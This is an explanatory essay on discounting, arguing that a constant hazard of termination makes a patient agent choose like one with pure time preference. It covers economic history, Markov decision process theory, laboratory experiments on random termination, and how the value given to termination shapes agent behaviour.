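# Discounting as survival probability, and whether it is compatible with zero pure time preference

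## Pure time preference, hazard rates and survival probabilities

Discounting is the practice of giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit would have today. Governments discount when they weigh the cost of a sea wall against the floods it will prevent, and people discount when they decide how much to save for old age. Some people discount because they want good things soon, while others don't mind waiting but might die before the benefit arrives. Moral philosophers have mostly criticized the first reason but not the second. The two reasons lead to much the same behavior, so they are easy to confuse.

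Suppose two agents can each have 100 units of well-being now or 130 units in ten years, and both take the 100. The first prefers benefits sooner and discounts them by about 3 percent for each year of delay, so the 130 units count for 130/1.03¹⁰, or 96.7. The second doesn't care when benefits arrive, but it thinks it has a 3 percent chance of dying in any given year. It therefore puts its chance of surviving the ten years at 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, which makes the later offer worth 95.9 units on average.

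An observer who saw only this choice could not tell the two agents apart. But if both were guaranteed to be alive in ten years, the second would switch to the 130, while the first would still take the 100.

### The basic terms

The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight on a payoff one period from now, relative to the same payoff now, whatever the reason for the discounting. If γ is 0.9 and a period is one year, a payoff next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same payoff today.

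One possible cause is *pure time preference*, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, with its size and probability held fixed. Its rate is ρ, and an agent that discounts for this reason alone has γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a payoff t periods away gets the weight 1/(1 + ρ)ᵗ. The first agent above has ρ = 0.03. The second has ρ = 0, which makes it a *patient agent*. It still shows *impatient behavior*, which means choosing a smaller earlier payoff over a larger later one, whatever the reason.

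Three terms help explain the second agent's reason. *Termination* is the event after which an agent no longer acts: death for a person, extinction for a species, shutdown for a machine. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance of termination in the next period, given survival so far. The *survival probability*, S(t), is the chance, judged from now, of still existing at time t. An example with 1,000 agents, each facing a hazard rate of 10 percent per period, shows how the hazard rate determines the survival probability.

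| Period | Agents at the start | Terminate during the period | Left at the end | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 810 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 810 | 81 | 729 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 729 | 73 | 656 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 656 | 66 | 590 | 0.59 |

The hazard in every row is 10 percent of the remaining agents, so the number of terminations shrinks as fewer agents remain. Adding the hazards therefore overstates the losses. Five periods at 10 percent add up to 50 percent, but only 41 percent of the agents have gone by the end of period 5. Multiplying the survival probabilities for each period gives the correct share of survivors, S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ, or S(t) = e^(−ht) if time is continuous and h is a rate per unit of time.

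If the hazard varies, each period contributes its own factor to the survival probability. Raising the hazard to 30 percent in period 3 alone lowers S(5) from 0.59 to 0.46 and leaves the weights on periods 1 and 2 unchanged. A constant rate of time preference can't reproduce the resulting kink in the survival curve.

*Survival discounting* means weighting a payoff at time t only by S(t). If an agent faces a hazard and also has pure time preference, its weights fall at an *effective discount rate* that combines all causes, ρ + h in the simplest case. For a patient agent under a constant hazard h, the *effective horizon* is 1/h, which is roughly how far ahead payoffs still matter. In the table, it is ten periods.

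The agent whose survival is uncertain can also be humanity as a whole. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) use *extinction discounting*, which weights each generation's well-being by the chance that humanity lasts long enough for that generation to exist. Their hazards include a brightening sun, asteroids, a supervolcano and a nearby gamma-ray burst, and they assume that human actions have at most a negligible effect on the chance of extinction. A hazard is *exogenous* if the agent can't affect it and *endogenous* if the agent can, as smokers can affect their own risk of dying.

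### How one number came to cover several motives

Economists did not always separate pure time preference from the risk of death. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the study of choices over time to the Scottish economist John Rae, who wanted to know in 1834 why some nations save more than others. Rae's reasons why people fail to save included the pull of immediate pleasure and the uncertainty of life. He wrote, "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," and said the same of people living in unhealthy places such as New Orleans and the West Indies.

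Rae added that the same people lived economically once they moved to the healthy parts of Europe, provided they avoided extravagant fashion. This comparison resembles the guarantee in the opening example, and it is the right kind of test because it looks at whether the same person's spending changes when the hazard does. However, Rae offered it as an observation, without figures, and a move across the Atlantic changes much more than life expectancy.

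Nearly a century later, the American economist Irving Fisher returned to the example of sailors in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). He wrote that sailors, especially unmarried ones, had a high "rate of time preference" because of the risk of shipwreck. His list of the causes of impatience included emphasis on the shortness and uncertainty of life, alongside short-sightedness and a weak will. By the definitions above, only some of these concern pure time preference. A sailor who correctly estimates his chances of survival and spends accordingly need not be weak-willed.

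In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed what is still the standard model in economics, in which a person adds up the utility (a numerical measure of well-being) of each period t, weighted by 1/(1 + ρ)ᵗ. The single number ρ combines all the motives that Rae and Fisher had described. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's popularity largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. An economist who fits it to the behavior of a spendthrift and of a sailor may well get the same ρ for both.

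Frederick and colleagues want to separate the motives again. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility.

### Discounting well-being and discounting money

The opening example used units of well-being because money would have introduced a third explanation for choosing the smaller, earlier amount. An agent that takes $100 now over $130 in ten years might expect to be rich by then and have little use for another $130. This explanation can hold even if the agent cares about its later self exactly as much as its present one and is certain of surviving.

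In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) pointed out that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, since they can exchange one for the other. That person's discount rate for utility may be quite different.

A short argument, built on Ramsey's, connects the two rates. Take someone who is saving the right amount, and let them put aside one more unit of consumption for a short time. It earns interest at the rate r. If the person discounts utility at the rate ρ, the wait costs them ρ. For the extra saving to be neither a gain nor a loss, the usefulness of one more unit of consumption (its marginal utility) must be falling at the rate r − ρ. Why would it fall? Because the person is getting richer. Say consumption grows at the rate g, and each 1 percent of growth cuts marginal utility by θ percent. Then marginal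 utility falls at the rate θg, and so

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, ρ the rate of pure time preference, g the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With θ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent and no pure time preference, r is 3 percent. A government could discount future consumption at that rate and still count every future person's well-being in full. If consumption per person will shrink by 1 percent a year, r is −1.5 percent, and the same government should value future consumption more than present consumption. Chichilnisky and colleagues raise this possibility for a world that climate change has made poor.

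They also quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought the θg term fairly uncontroversial and ρ very controversial. ρ is controversial because a rate of 2 percent makes a life that begins 35 years from now count for half as much as an identical life that begins today, even if the later person is no richer and no less likely to exist.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, notes that the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + θg, holds at an optimum and only under strong assumptions, including that θ is constant and populations are identical. The formula also has no separate term for the hazard rate, h. Termination removes well-being itself, not just the usefulness of extra money, so h belongs next to ρ, as in r = ρ + h + θg. Many economists instead include h in ρ, so a positive "pure rate of time preference" in a policy model may reflect only a guess about extinction. Mintz-Woo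 therefore finds the name misleading and prefers "utility discount rate."

### Sidgwick and Ramsey

The moral case against pure time preference is older than any of these formulas. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) makes it first for a single life, with the principle that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He adds that a person may reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain. Jeremy Bentham had listed nearness among the things that make a pleasure worth more, and Sidgwick answers in a footnote that it is reasonable to ignore nearness except where it reduces uncertainty. He says that his feelings a year from now should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could forecast them equally well.

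He then extends the thought to other people. From a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness," so a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. He again allows an exception, because the effects of present actions on later people are more uncertain, and so is the existence of those people. Allowing for uncertainty about their existence amounts to extinction discounting, though he doesn't call it that. Uncertainty about effects is much wider, since a dam may silt up or a later government may reverse a policy even if everybody is still alive.

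Ramsey's theory does not discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones, since he thinks doing so is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination." He was writing about an imaginary community that "goes on for ever" and never suffers a misfortune that sweeps away its savings. Every hazard in such a community is zero, so pure time preference is the only ground left for discounting utility. His remark is therefore not quite a ban on discounting utility for any reason, though people often quote it as one. Mintz-Woo also reads Ramsey as writing about choice under certainty, and sees no conflict between the remark and a discount for risk.

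Ramsey wrote that the most serious omission from his analysis was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. This danger differs from termination, in which everyone dies and no one is left to benefit. An earthquake that destroys factories but spares people leaves them poorer, so anything that does reach them is worth more to them.

He also found that a man who lives for a fixed number of years and doesn't discount his utility saves less than someone who lives for ever. So the best-known opponent of discounting had already described a patient person whose saving looks impatient because his life is short.

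In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, Ramsey had been willing to discount the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) consider whether he changed his mind or only adjusted his stated view for a journal. They favor a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate a society should use. That seems plausible, since a person's own feelings about the far future don't settle how a nation should treat the people who will live in it.

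Later economists criticized pure time preference more harshly, with Roy Harrod calling it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion." On the other side, Tjalling Koopmans argued that no well-behaved ranking of infinitely long futures can treat all generations equally.

### Justifying a discount factor and imitating one

The sailor and the spendthrift can have the same discount factor, and under a constant hazard rate they can make the same choice between any dated payoffs. When does a survival probability justify a discount factor, and when does it merely have the same value?

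Mintz-Woo proposes two conditions for turning an event's probability into a discount on utility. The event must come from outside the decision-maker's model, and once it has happened, it must make no difference which option the decision-maker chose. Extinction ordinarily meets both conditions. If nobody is alive in 2200, it no longer matters whether somebody built a sea wall in 2030. The unmarried sailor's death also meets them, if he cares about nothing after it. The death of a sailor with children doesn't, at least for his savings, because the money still does some good after he dies. S(t) is therefore the wrong weight for what he leaves behind, even though his survival curve is the same as the unmarried sailor's.

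Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit object to discounting for time "rather than" for probability. They would multiply an unlikely benefit by its probability and ignore its date. Mintz-Woo calls this a false choice, since probabilities that fall steadily with time generate a positive discount rate anyway, and a rate is much easier to use than a full list of everything that might happen. He is right about steady risk, but the objection has force when the risk varies between periods, as in the example with a 30 percent hazard in period 3, because no single rate is then correct for every date. Their approach also guards against counting the same risk twice, which happens when an analyst multiplies a benefit by the chance that people will be there to enjoy it and then applies a discount rate that includes extinction.

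Simon Caney goes further and denies that risk is a reason to discount. According to Mintz-Woo, Caney holds that it makes no difference whether the probability of a harm from climate change is 100 percent or 85 percent. Caney sometimes limits this claim to violations of human rights, where it is easier to accept. As a general rule, it would forbid the second agent from taking into account that it might be dead in ten years.

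Mintz-Woo's second condition is harder to meet. Suppose the second agent can spend its 100 units on a treatment that halves its yearly chance of dying. The hazard is then endogenous. Because the treatment would change the survival curve, the original curve can't provide fixed weights for comparing the options.

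## Why a patient agent under a constant hazard chooses like a discounter

The two agents in the opening example valued 130 units in ten years at 96.7 and 95.9. The figures differ because a 3 percent yearly chance of dying reduces the weight on later payoffs slightly more than a 3 percent rate of time preference does. If the first agent's rate were 3.09 percent, its discount factor would be 0.97, the same as the second agent's yearly chance of survival. The two would then value every dated payoff exactly alike, as long as nothing the second agent does can change its hazard.

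### The derivation

A patient agent receives u₀ now, u₁ next period, u₂ the period after, and so on until termination. Between each period and the next, it faces a chance h of termination. It wants to maximize its expected total.

The total depends on how long the agent lasts. With probability h it gets only u₀. With probability (1 − h)h it survives once and then terminates, so it gets u₀ + u₁. With probability (1 − h)²h it gets u₀ + u₁ + u₂, and so on. The expected total is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its probability.

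The connection with discounting appears when the terms are in order of date. The payoff u₀ belongs to every possible lifetime, so its weight is 1. The payoff u₁ belongs to every lifetime except the shortest, so its weight is 1 − h. The two shortest lifetimes lack u₂, and their probabilities add up to h + (1 − h)h, which leaves u₂ a weight of (1 − h)². In general, a payoff counts only if the agent is alive to receive it, and so

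expected total = u₀ + (1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + … = Σ (1 − h)ᵗuₜ.

A discounter that is certain to live forever adds up γᵗuₜ instead. If γ = 1 − h, the two sums are the same term by term, so the two agents rank all streams of payoffs the same way.

Suppose the mortal agent also has pure time preference at rate ρ, with a discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + ρ). The weight on a payoff t periods away is then (γ(1 − h))ᵗ. In continuous time the weight is e^(−(ρ + h)t), so the effective discount rate is exactly ρ + h. In discrete time the rate is (ρ + h)/(1 − h), which is a little higher, at 3.06 percent for ρ = 1 percent and h = 2 percent.

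A hazard of 2 percent a year gives a patient agent an 82 percent chance of surviving ten years. An offer of 130 units in ten years is therefore worth 106 now, and the agent turns down 100 now to wait for it. If the 130 units come only after twenty years, the chance of survival is 67 percent, the offer is worth 87, and the agent takes the 100. The agent switches at a delay of about thirteen years. Adding 1 percent of pure time preference lowers the value of the ten-year offer from 106 to 96, so the agent takes the 100 instead.

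### Why the agent keeps to its plan

An agent that discounts only for a constant hazard sticks to a plan to wait, whereas people often change their minds when the moment comes. Suppose it can choose between 100 units in year 10 and 130 in year 20, with the same 2 percent hazard. Today the offers are worth 82 and 87, so it plans to wait for the 130. If it is alive in year 10 and may choose again, the 100 has become certain and the 130 is worth 106. The agent had to survive to year 10 to receive either payoff, so reaching that year raises both values by the same factor and can't change their order.

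A hazard that varied on a known schedule would preserve the plan for the same reason. A constant hazard also means that an agent who survives to year 10 faces the same problem it faced at the start. Its chance of lasting another s years is (1 − h)ˢ, however long it has already lived, and its effective horizon is still 50 years.

### What choices reveal

Choices between dated payoffs depend only on the sum ρ + h, so they can't be used to separate ρ from h. An agent with ρ = 0 and h = 3 percent will accept and refuse the same offers as one with ρ = 1 percent and h = 2 percent, or one with ρ = 3 percent and h = 0. Larger samples, longer delays and bigger amounts don't help, because the additional choices depend on the same sum.

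An observer could separate pure time preference from the hazard by seeing how the agent chooses when its survival is guaranteed, as in the opening example, or by estimating the hazard from independent evidence and subtracting it from the total discount rate. The observer must subtract the hazard the agent believes it faces, which may differ from the actual hazard given in a mortality table. If a healthy man wrongly expects to die young, an economist who relies on the table will attribute the extra discounting to pure time preference.

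The same difficulty arises in the laboratory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) rolled a die to decide whether a game would continue, so the hazard was known. He pointed out that participants might still expect the experimenter to stop the session early, since no experiment can go on forever. Their real discount factor would then depend on both the die and their own beliefs about early stopping. Dal Bó ignored pure time preference because the rounds were close together and everyone was paid at the end.

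### Yaari's consumer and the effect of annuities

The idea that uncertain survival justifies discounting was already old when economists built it into a formal theory of saving. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) multiplied the utility of consumption at each age by both the probability of being alive and a subjective discount function. His model keeps the hazard separate from pure time preference, and it became the usual starting point for studying saving under uncertain survival.

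However, a consumer who discounts by survival probability does not always spend more in earlier years. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Barro and Friedman (1977) model a consumer with no pure time preference, who discounts later utility only by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. The interest rate is zero, and the consumer can buy annuities and life insurance at actuarially fair prices, at which the seller neither gains nor loses on average. The consumer's best plan is to spend the same amount in every year of life.

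Suppose an agent has savings of 1,000 units and no other income, a 10 percent hazard, and a marginal utility that halves whenever its consumption doubles. Without annuities, it spends 100 units in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third, because it may not live to enjoy what it keeps. If many such agents pool their savings and each puts in 90 units for next year, the nine tenths who survive can take out 100 each. The agent gives a unit of consumption next year only 0.9 of the weight of a unit today, but it has to put only 0.9 of a unit into the pool to get it. These two effects cancel, and the agent can spend 100 units every year for as long as it lives.

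Barro and Friedman concluded that uncertain survival is no reason for time preference when fair insurance is available. They named Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, Arthur Pigou and Milton Friedman as economists who had argued that it was. The disagreement is about spending, so the derivation above still holds. With the annuity, the hazard no longer affects the agent's spending, but the agent still weights its future utility by S(t) and would still refuse a late benefit that it could not trade.

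Fair annuities would help separate the two parts of the effective discount rate, the hazard and pure time preference. At a zero interest rate, the hazard would no longer make an annuity holder's spending fall over time, so any fall would point to pure time preference. This method works for individuals because some members of an annuity pool die while others survive to collect, but humanity as a whole has no such pool for the risk of extinction.

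### The random-horizon lemma

In computer science and control theory, the same result is a statement about *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each state, and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, but if the process never ends, the total may be infinite, making comparisons between policies meaningless.

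Modelers often add a discount factor to keep the total payoff finite, but a constant chance that the process ends also does this. When Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which two players jointly determine the next state, he required that play end with probability 1, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if every move has at least a chance s of ending the game, and no single payoff is larger than M, the expected total can't exceed M/s. With payoffs of at most 1 and a 2 percent chance of ending, the limit is 50.

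Mansour (1999), in *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, proves that the two remedies are equivalent, using the step from lifetimes to dates shown above. His proof assumes bounded rewards and a final value of zero for every state. He also turns a discounted process into an undiscounted one by adding a "black hole" state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. The agent enters it from every other state with probability 1 − γ, and all the original transition probabilities are multiplied by γ.

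The lemma covers more than a choice between dated payoffs. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) states it for every policy and every starting state, crediting a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman. So even if the agent can gamble, explore or react to surprises, the best policy for the discounted process is also the best one for the process that ends at random. The paper's examples of random termination are an engine failure, an organism's death and someone shutting down a robot. It lists the preference for early rewards as a separate meaning of γ.

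Some researchers prefer to interpret discounting as a chance of termination. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision* (2016) calls it a mistake to regard discounted problems as having an infinite horizon, since each step has a fixed chance of being the last. This is too strong as a claim about all discounted problems, because the formula fits an agent that never ends and prefers its rewards early equally well. We can only tell which description is true if we know something about the agent or its surroundings.

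If a machine has a limited life, the lemma can be used to set γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a controller that acts once an hour. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so the hourly chance of survival must be about 0.999998, which corresponds to an ordinary hazard of 1.8 percent a year. A discount factor close to 1 may therefore mean only that the periods are short, and two agents' discount factors can be meaningfully compared only when they refer to the same length of time.

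### The five assumptions

The equivalence depends on five assumptions:

- Termination is worth zero, and the agent's earlier choices have no value to it afterward. A fixed loss at death would do no harm here, because it would lower the value of every option equally. The sailor who saves for his children breaks the assumption.
- The agent is neutral to risk about its total lifetime utility. It finds a certain total of 50 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. The derivation needs this because the expected value of a sum splits into one term for each date. The expected value of the square root of a sum does not.
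- The agent knows the hazard. If it can't tell whether h is 1 percent or 3 percent, its survival curve is an average of two curves and no longer falls at a constant rate.
- The hazard is constant, which means that it is the same in every period and every state. A miner whose risk is higher underground has no single discount factor that is right both there and at home.
- The hazard is exogenous. An agent that could pay to lower it would be choosing its own weights.

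If the hazard changes on a known, fixed schedule, the survival probability S(t) is still the right weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states this more general form, in which the discount function equals the probability of not having terminated yet. The result fails more seriously if the agent cares about what follows termination, is averse to risk about its total reward, or can alter its hazard, because survival probabilities alone may then rank its options wrongly.

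Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles such cases with two separate quantities. One is the usual fixed γ, which the paper treats as a random stopping time independent of the agent's behavior. The other is a probability of continuing that varies with the state and action. Their product would look like a single discount on later rewards, but the agent can influence only the probability of continuing.

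### How people respond to random termination

The equivalence is a theorem, but experiments can test whether people weigh an uncertain future as a patient agent should. Economists have collected much evidence on this, mostly because they needed a way to study endless games in a session of an hour or two. Since Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's work in 1978, the standard method has been to end the game with probability h after each round. The chance of another round, 1 − h, is called the *continuation probability*.

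The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in the current round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a repeated game, a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The more likely those rounds are, the more the player stands to lose, so the rate of cooperation roughly measures how much weight players put on the future.

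Early results were inconsistent. Roth and Murnighan found that cooperation in the first round rose from 19 to 36 percent as the continuation probability went from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their second study, five years later, it rose to 37 percent at a probability of 0.5 and then fell to 29 percent. Players in both experiments were not paid in proportion to their points, which Dal Bó regards as a serious flaw.

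Dal Bó's own experiment had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned money for each point. They cooperated in about 9 percent of their choices when the game was certain to end after one round, 27 percent when the continuation probability was 1/2, and 37 percent when it was 3/4. A higher continuation probability also makes games longer on average, which might itself increase cooperation, so he had other students play games with a fixed length of four rounds, the average length at a continuation probability of 3/4. In the first round, 46 percent cooperated under random termination and 35 percent under the fixed length. By the fourth round the figures were 35 and 11 percent. Players in the fixed-length games knew by then that no rounds remained, while those under random termination faced the same hazard as in round one.

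These results show that people respond to a hazard, but not whether they respond to it as they would to discounting. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the two directly with 192 students at New York University. Every version of their game had an overall discount factor of 0.75. In the standard version, each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another. In a second, the first four rounds always took place, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round, and random termination began only afterward. A third used random termination with constant payoffs, but players learned only after each block of four rounds whether the game had already ended, and rounds played after the end earned nothing.

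| Version | Average rounds played | Cooperated in round 1 | Estimated share who always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random termination | 4.5 | 75% | 14% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random termination | 7.5 | 53% | 26% |
| Random termination in blocks | 6.1 | 61% | 25% |

The students cooperated much more when the future was uncertain than when it was certain but worth less. An agent that followed the theorem would have had no reason to treat the two differently. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers changed the payoffs so that steady cooperation was no longer worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.75. First-round cooperation fell sharply in every version, to between 18 and 25 percent, so the students did take the future into account under both methods.

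It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from discounting itself. The version with blocks had no shrinking payoffs, yet its students also cooperated less than those in the standard version, and about as many of them always defected as in the version with discounting. Longer games or an unfamiliar procedure may explain part of the difference. Fréchette and Yuksel also mention an earlier bargaining experiment by Rami Zwick and colleagues, in which random termination gave results quite similar to those of studies with shrinking payoffs. A repeated prisoner's dilemma also often has no single correct choice, because the best response depends on what the other player will do, so two groups can behave differently without either making a mistake.

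Risk aversion is another possible explanation, since the equivalence assumes that players are risk neutral about their total earnings. Fréchette and Yuksel think risk aversion makes little difference at the small stakes of such experiments. They cite work by Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues, who paid players only for the last round of each game. These players had no total to be risk averse about, while the chance that any given round would be the last fell over time just as a discount factor would. They behaved the same way as players who were paid for every round.

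In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed uncertainty about the other player by replacing that player with a computer program. The program cooperated until the human defected and then defected for the rest of the game. The players knew this, and before each choice they could see what the program would do. Mutual cooperation earned a player 75 points a round. Defecting at once earned 120 points in that round and 30 in each later round.

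Cooperating gives up 45 points now and gains 45 in every later round, so it raises the player's expected total if the player can expect more than one further round. The expected number of further rounds is one ninth at a continuation probability of 0.1, one at 0.5, and a little over two at 0.7. A patient player who maximizes expected points should therefore cooperate whenever the continuation probability is above 0.5 and never when it is below.

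Among 100 students, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7. Among 149 online workers, it rose from 25.5 to 74 percent. A later group of 101 students played in person with higher continuation probabilities, and their cooperation rose from 15 percent at 0.1 to 78 percent at 0.85. Players responded strongly to the hazard, but too gradually. More than half of those in the first two groups cooperated at 0.4, where defecting earns more. Only 2 of the 100 students, 1 of the 149 online workers and 3 of the 101 later students made the best choice in every round.

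Many players also acted as though the hazard rose with each round they survived, even though they had been told what it was. They cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently because they thought the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and compare it to the gambler's fallacy. A player who has survived three rounds at a continuation probability of 0.7 still has a 70 percent chance of another, so if it was right to cooperate in round one, it is right to cooperate now. End-timing became more common with practice, rising from 10 to 14 percent of games among the first group of students. These players broke with the derivation at the step where a constant hazard makes the agent keep to its plan.

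Duffy and colleagues also asked the first two groups how willing they were to give up something today in order to benefit more in the future. Among students who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, those who described themselves as more patient cooperated more. The online workers showed the same but weaker tendency. There was no such link among higher scorers. Each session lasted about an hour, so by design pure time preference should have had almost no effect on anyone's choices. The researchers suggest that people with a weaker grasp of the game fall back on habits from everyday life. If so, a discount rate inferred from these players' choices would reflect some of their ordinary patience as well as the hazard.

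## What termination is worth and how risk about its date is weighed

A terminated agent receives nothing, which the derivation above treated as a utility of zero. If the agent can't affect its hazard, any other fixed number would work just as well.

Suppose being terminated is worth d per period. At time t the agent either still exists, with probability S(t), and receives uₜ, or it has ended and receives d. The expected value of that period is

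S(t)uₜ + (1 − S(t))d = d + S(t)(uₜ − d).

The first d on the right is the same whatever the agent does, so valuing termination at d has the same effect as valuing it at zero and subtracting d from every payoff the agent receives while it exists. Under an exogenous hazard, the subtracted amount, S(t)d, is also the same for every option. The value of d therefore does not affect choice, and an agent that dreads death accepts the same offers of dated payoffs as one that would welcome it. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier 2007) makes the same point about Yaari's model of saving, where adding a constant to the utility of being alive does not change how the consumer ranks spending plans.

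When an action changes S(t), d matters again. Suppose an agent can choose a quiet life, with 1 unit of utility a year and a 2 percent hazard, or an exciting one, with 2 units a year and a 5 percent hazard. The table shows what each life adds, on average, compared with terminating at once.

| Value of termination per year (d) | Quiet life | Exciting life |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 60 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
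| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | −100 | −20 |

The agent switches from the quiet life to the exciting one when d passes one third. At d = 3, both lives are worse than no life, and the agent would terminate immediately if it could.

A final state with zero reward can therefore represent a goal if all other rewards are negative, and an undesirable end if they are all positive (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024, *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*). The first case is like that of a traveler who pays for every mile and wants to arrive, and the second is like that of a worker who is paid every day and wants the job to last.

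### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the role of this zero in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. An agent that receives no observation has nothing to respond to, so it never acts again.

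They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state like Mansour's black hole, with a reward of zero forever. Histories in which the agent survives have the same probabilities and rewards in both versions. In histories in which it dies, death adds no further rewards and the black hole adds only zeros, so every policy has the same value in both versions. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, although its design doesn't specify that value.

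Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows the true probabilities and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If its rewards are never negative and at least one action has some value, the agent avoids the fatal action. If its rewards are all negative, it takes the fatal action, because zero is the highest total it can get. A designer could turn the first agent into the second by subtracting a constant from every reward.

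This is surprising because such a subtraction normally makes no difference to a reward-maximizing agent. It matters here because it lowers the rewards for living but leaves the implicit reward for death at zero. In the formula above, subtracting 1 from every living reward has the same effect as raising d by 1. If the designer adds an explicit death state and subtracts the same amount from its reward, the agent's behavior doesn't change.

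*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a version of AIXI that can assign any utility, not just zero, to a history that stops. In one example, an agent chooses at every step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of termination before the reward arrives. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. If being dead is worth zero, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. The risky action would be better if being dead were worth more than 0.5 per step.

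Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that missing probability has to mean death. It might mean only that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. A cautious agent could then assume the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, this gives the same values as assigning death a value of zero. But in the example the lowest reward is 1, so the same assumption raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent should take the risk. Whether the agent avoids the risk therefore depends on how its designer interprets the missing probability.

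### The same effect in trained agents

Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI. However, researchers have found much the same effect in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and trains an agent on it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how agents with only positive rewards tend to prolong an episode when they should be finishing a task, while agents with only negative rewards tend to end it as soon as possible. Both happen because the final state implicitly has a reward of zero.

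*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test environments, includes a pair that reveals this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. An algorithm that favors early endings does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1. The same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is on an ordinary task, if that task happens to require ending early.

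*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the final state from the expert's demonstrations. If that reward is r per step and the discount factor is γ, reaching the end adds γr/(1 − γ) to the agent's return. With γ = 0.99 and r = −0.1, ending lowers the return by 9.9, whereas without the learned reward it would add nothing.

### Goals that outlast the agent

In all these cases, termination had a fixed value. If an agent cares about what happens after it is gone, however, that value depends on what the agent did beforehand.

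A forester who has a 2 percent chance of dying each year plants an oak today. She has a 36 percent chance of being alive in year 50. If she wants to sit in its shade then, the shade has a weight of 0.36. If she only wants the tree to be standing, that result keeps its full weight of 1, because her death doesn't affect it. An oak that she plans to plant in year 50 has a weight of 0.36 either way, since she must be alive to plant it.

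The hazard thus discounts late actions, but it doesn't discount the late consequences of early actions.

| Agent acts in | Result comes in | Weight if the agent must be alive to benefit | Weight if only the result matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 50 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Year 25 | Year 50 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Year 50 | Year 50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Year 50 | Year 100 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

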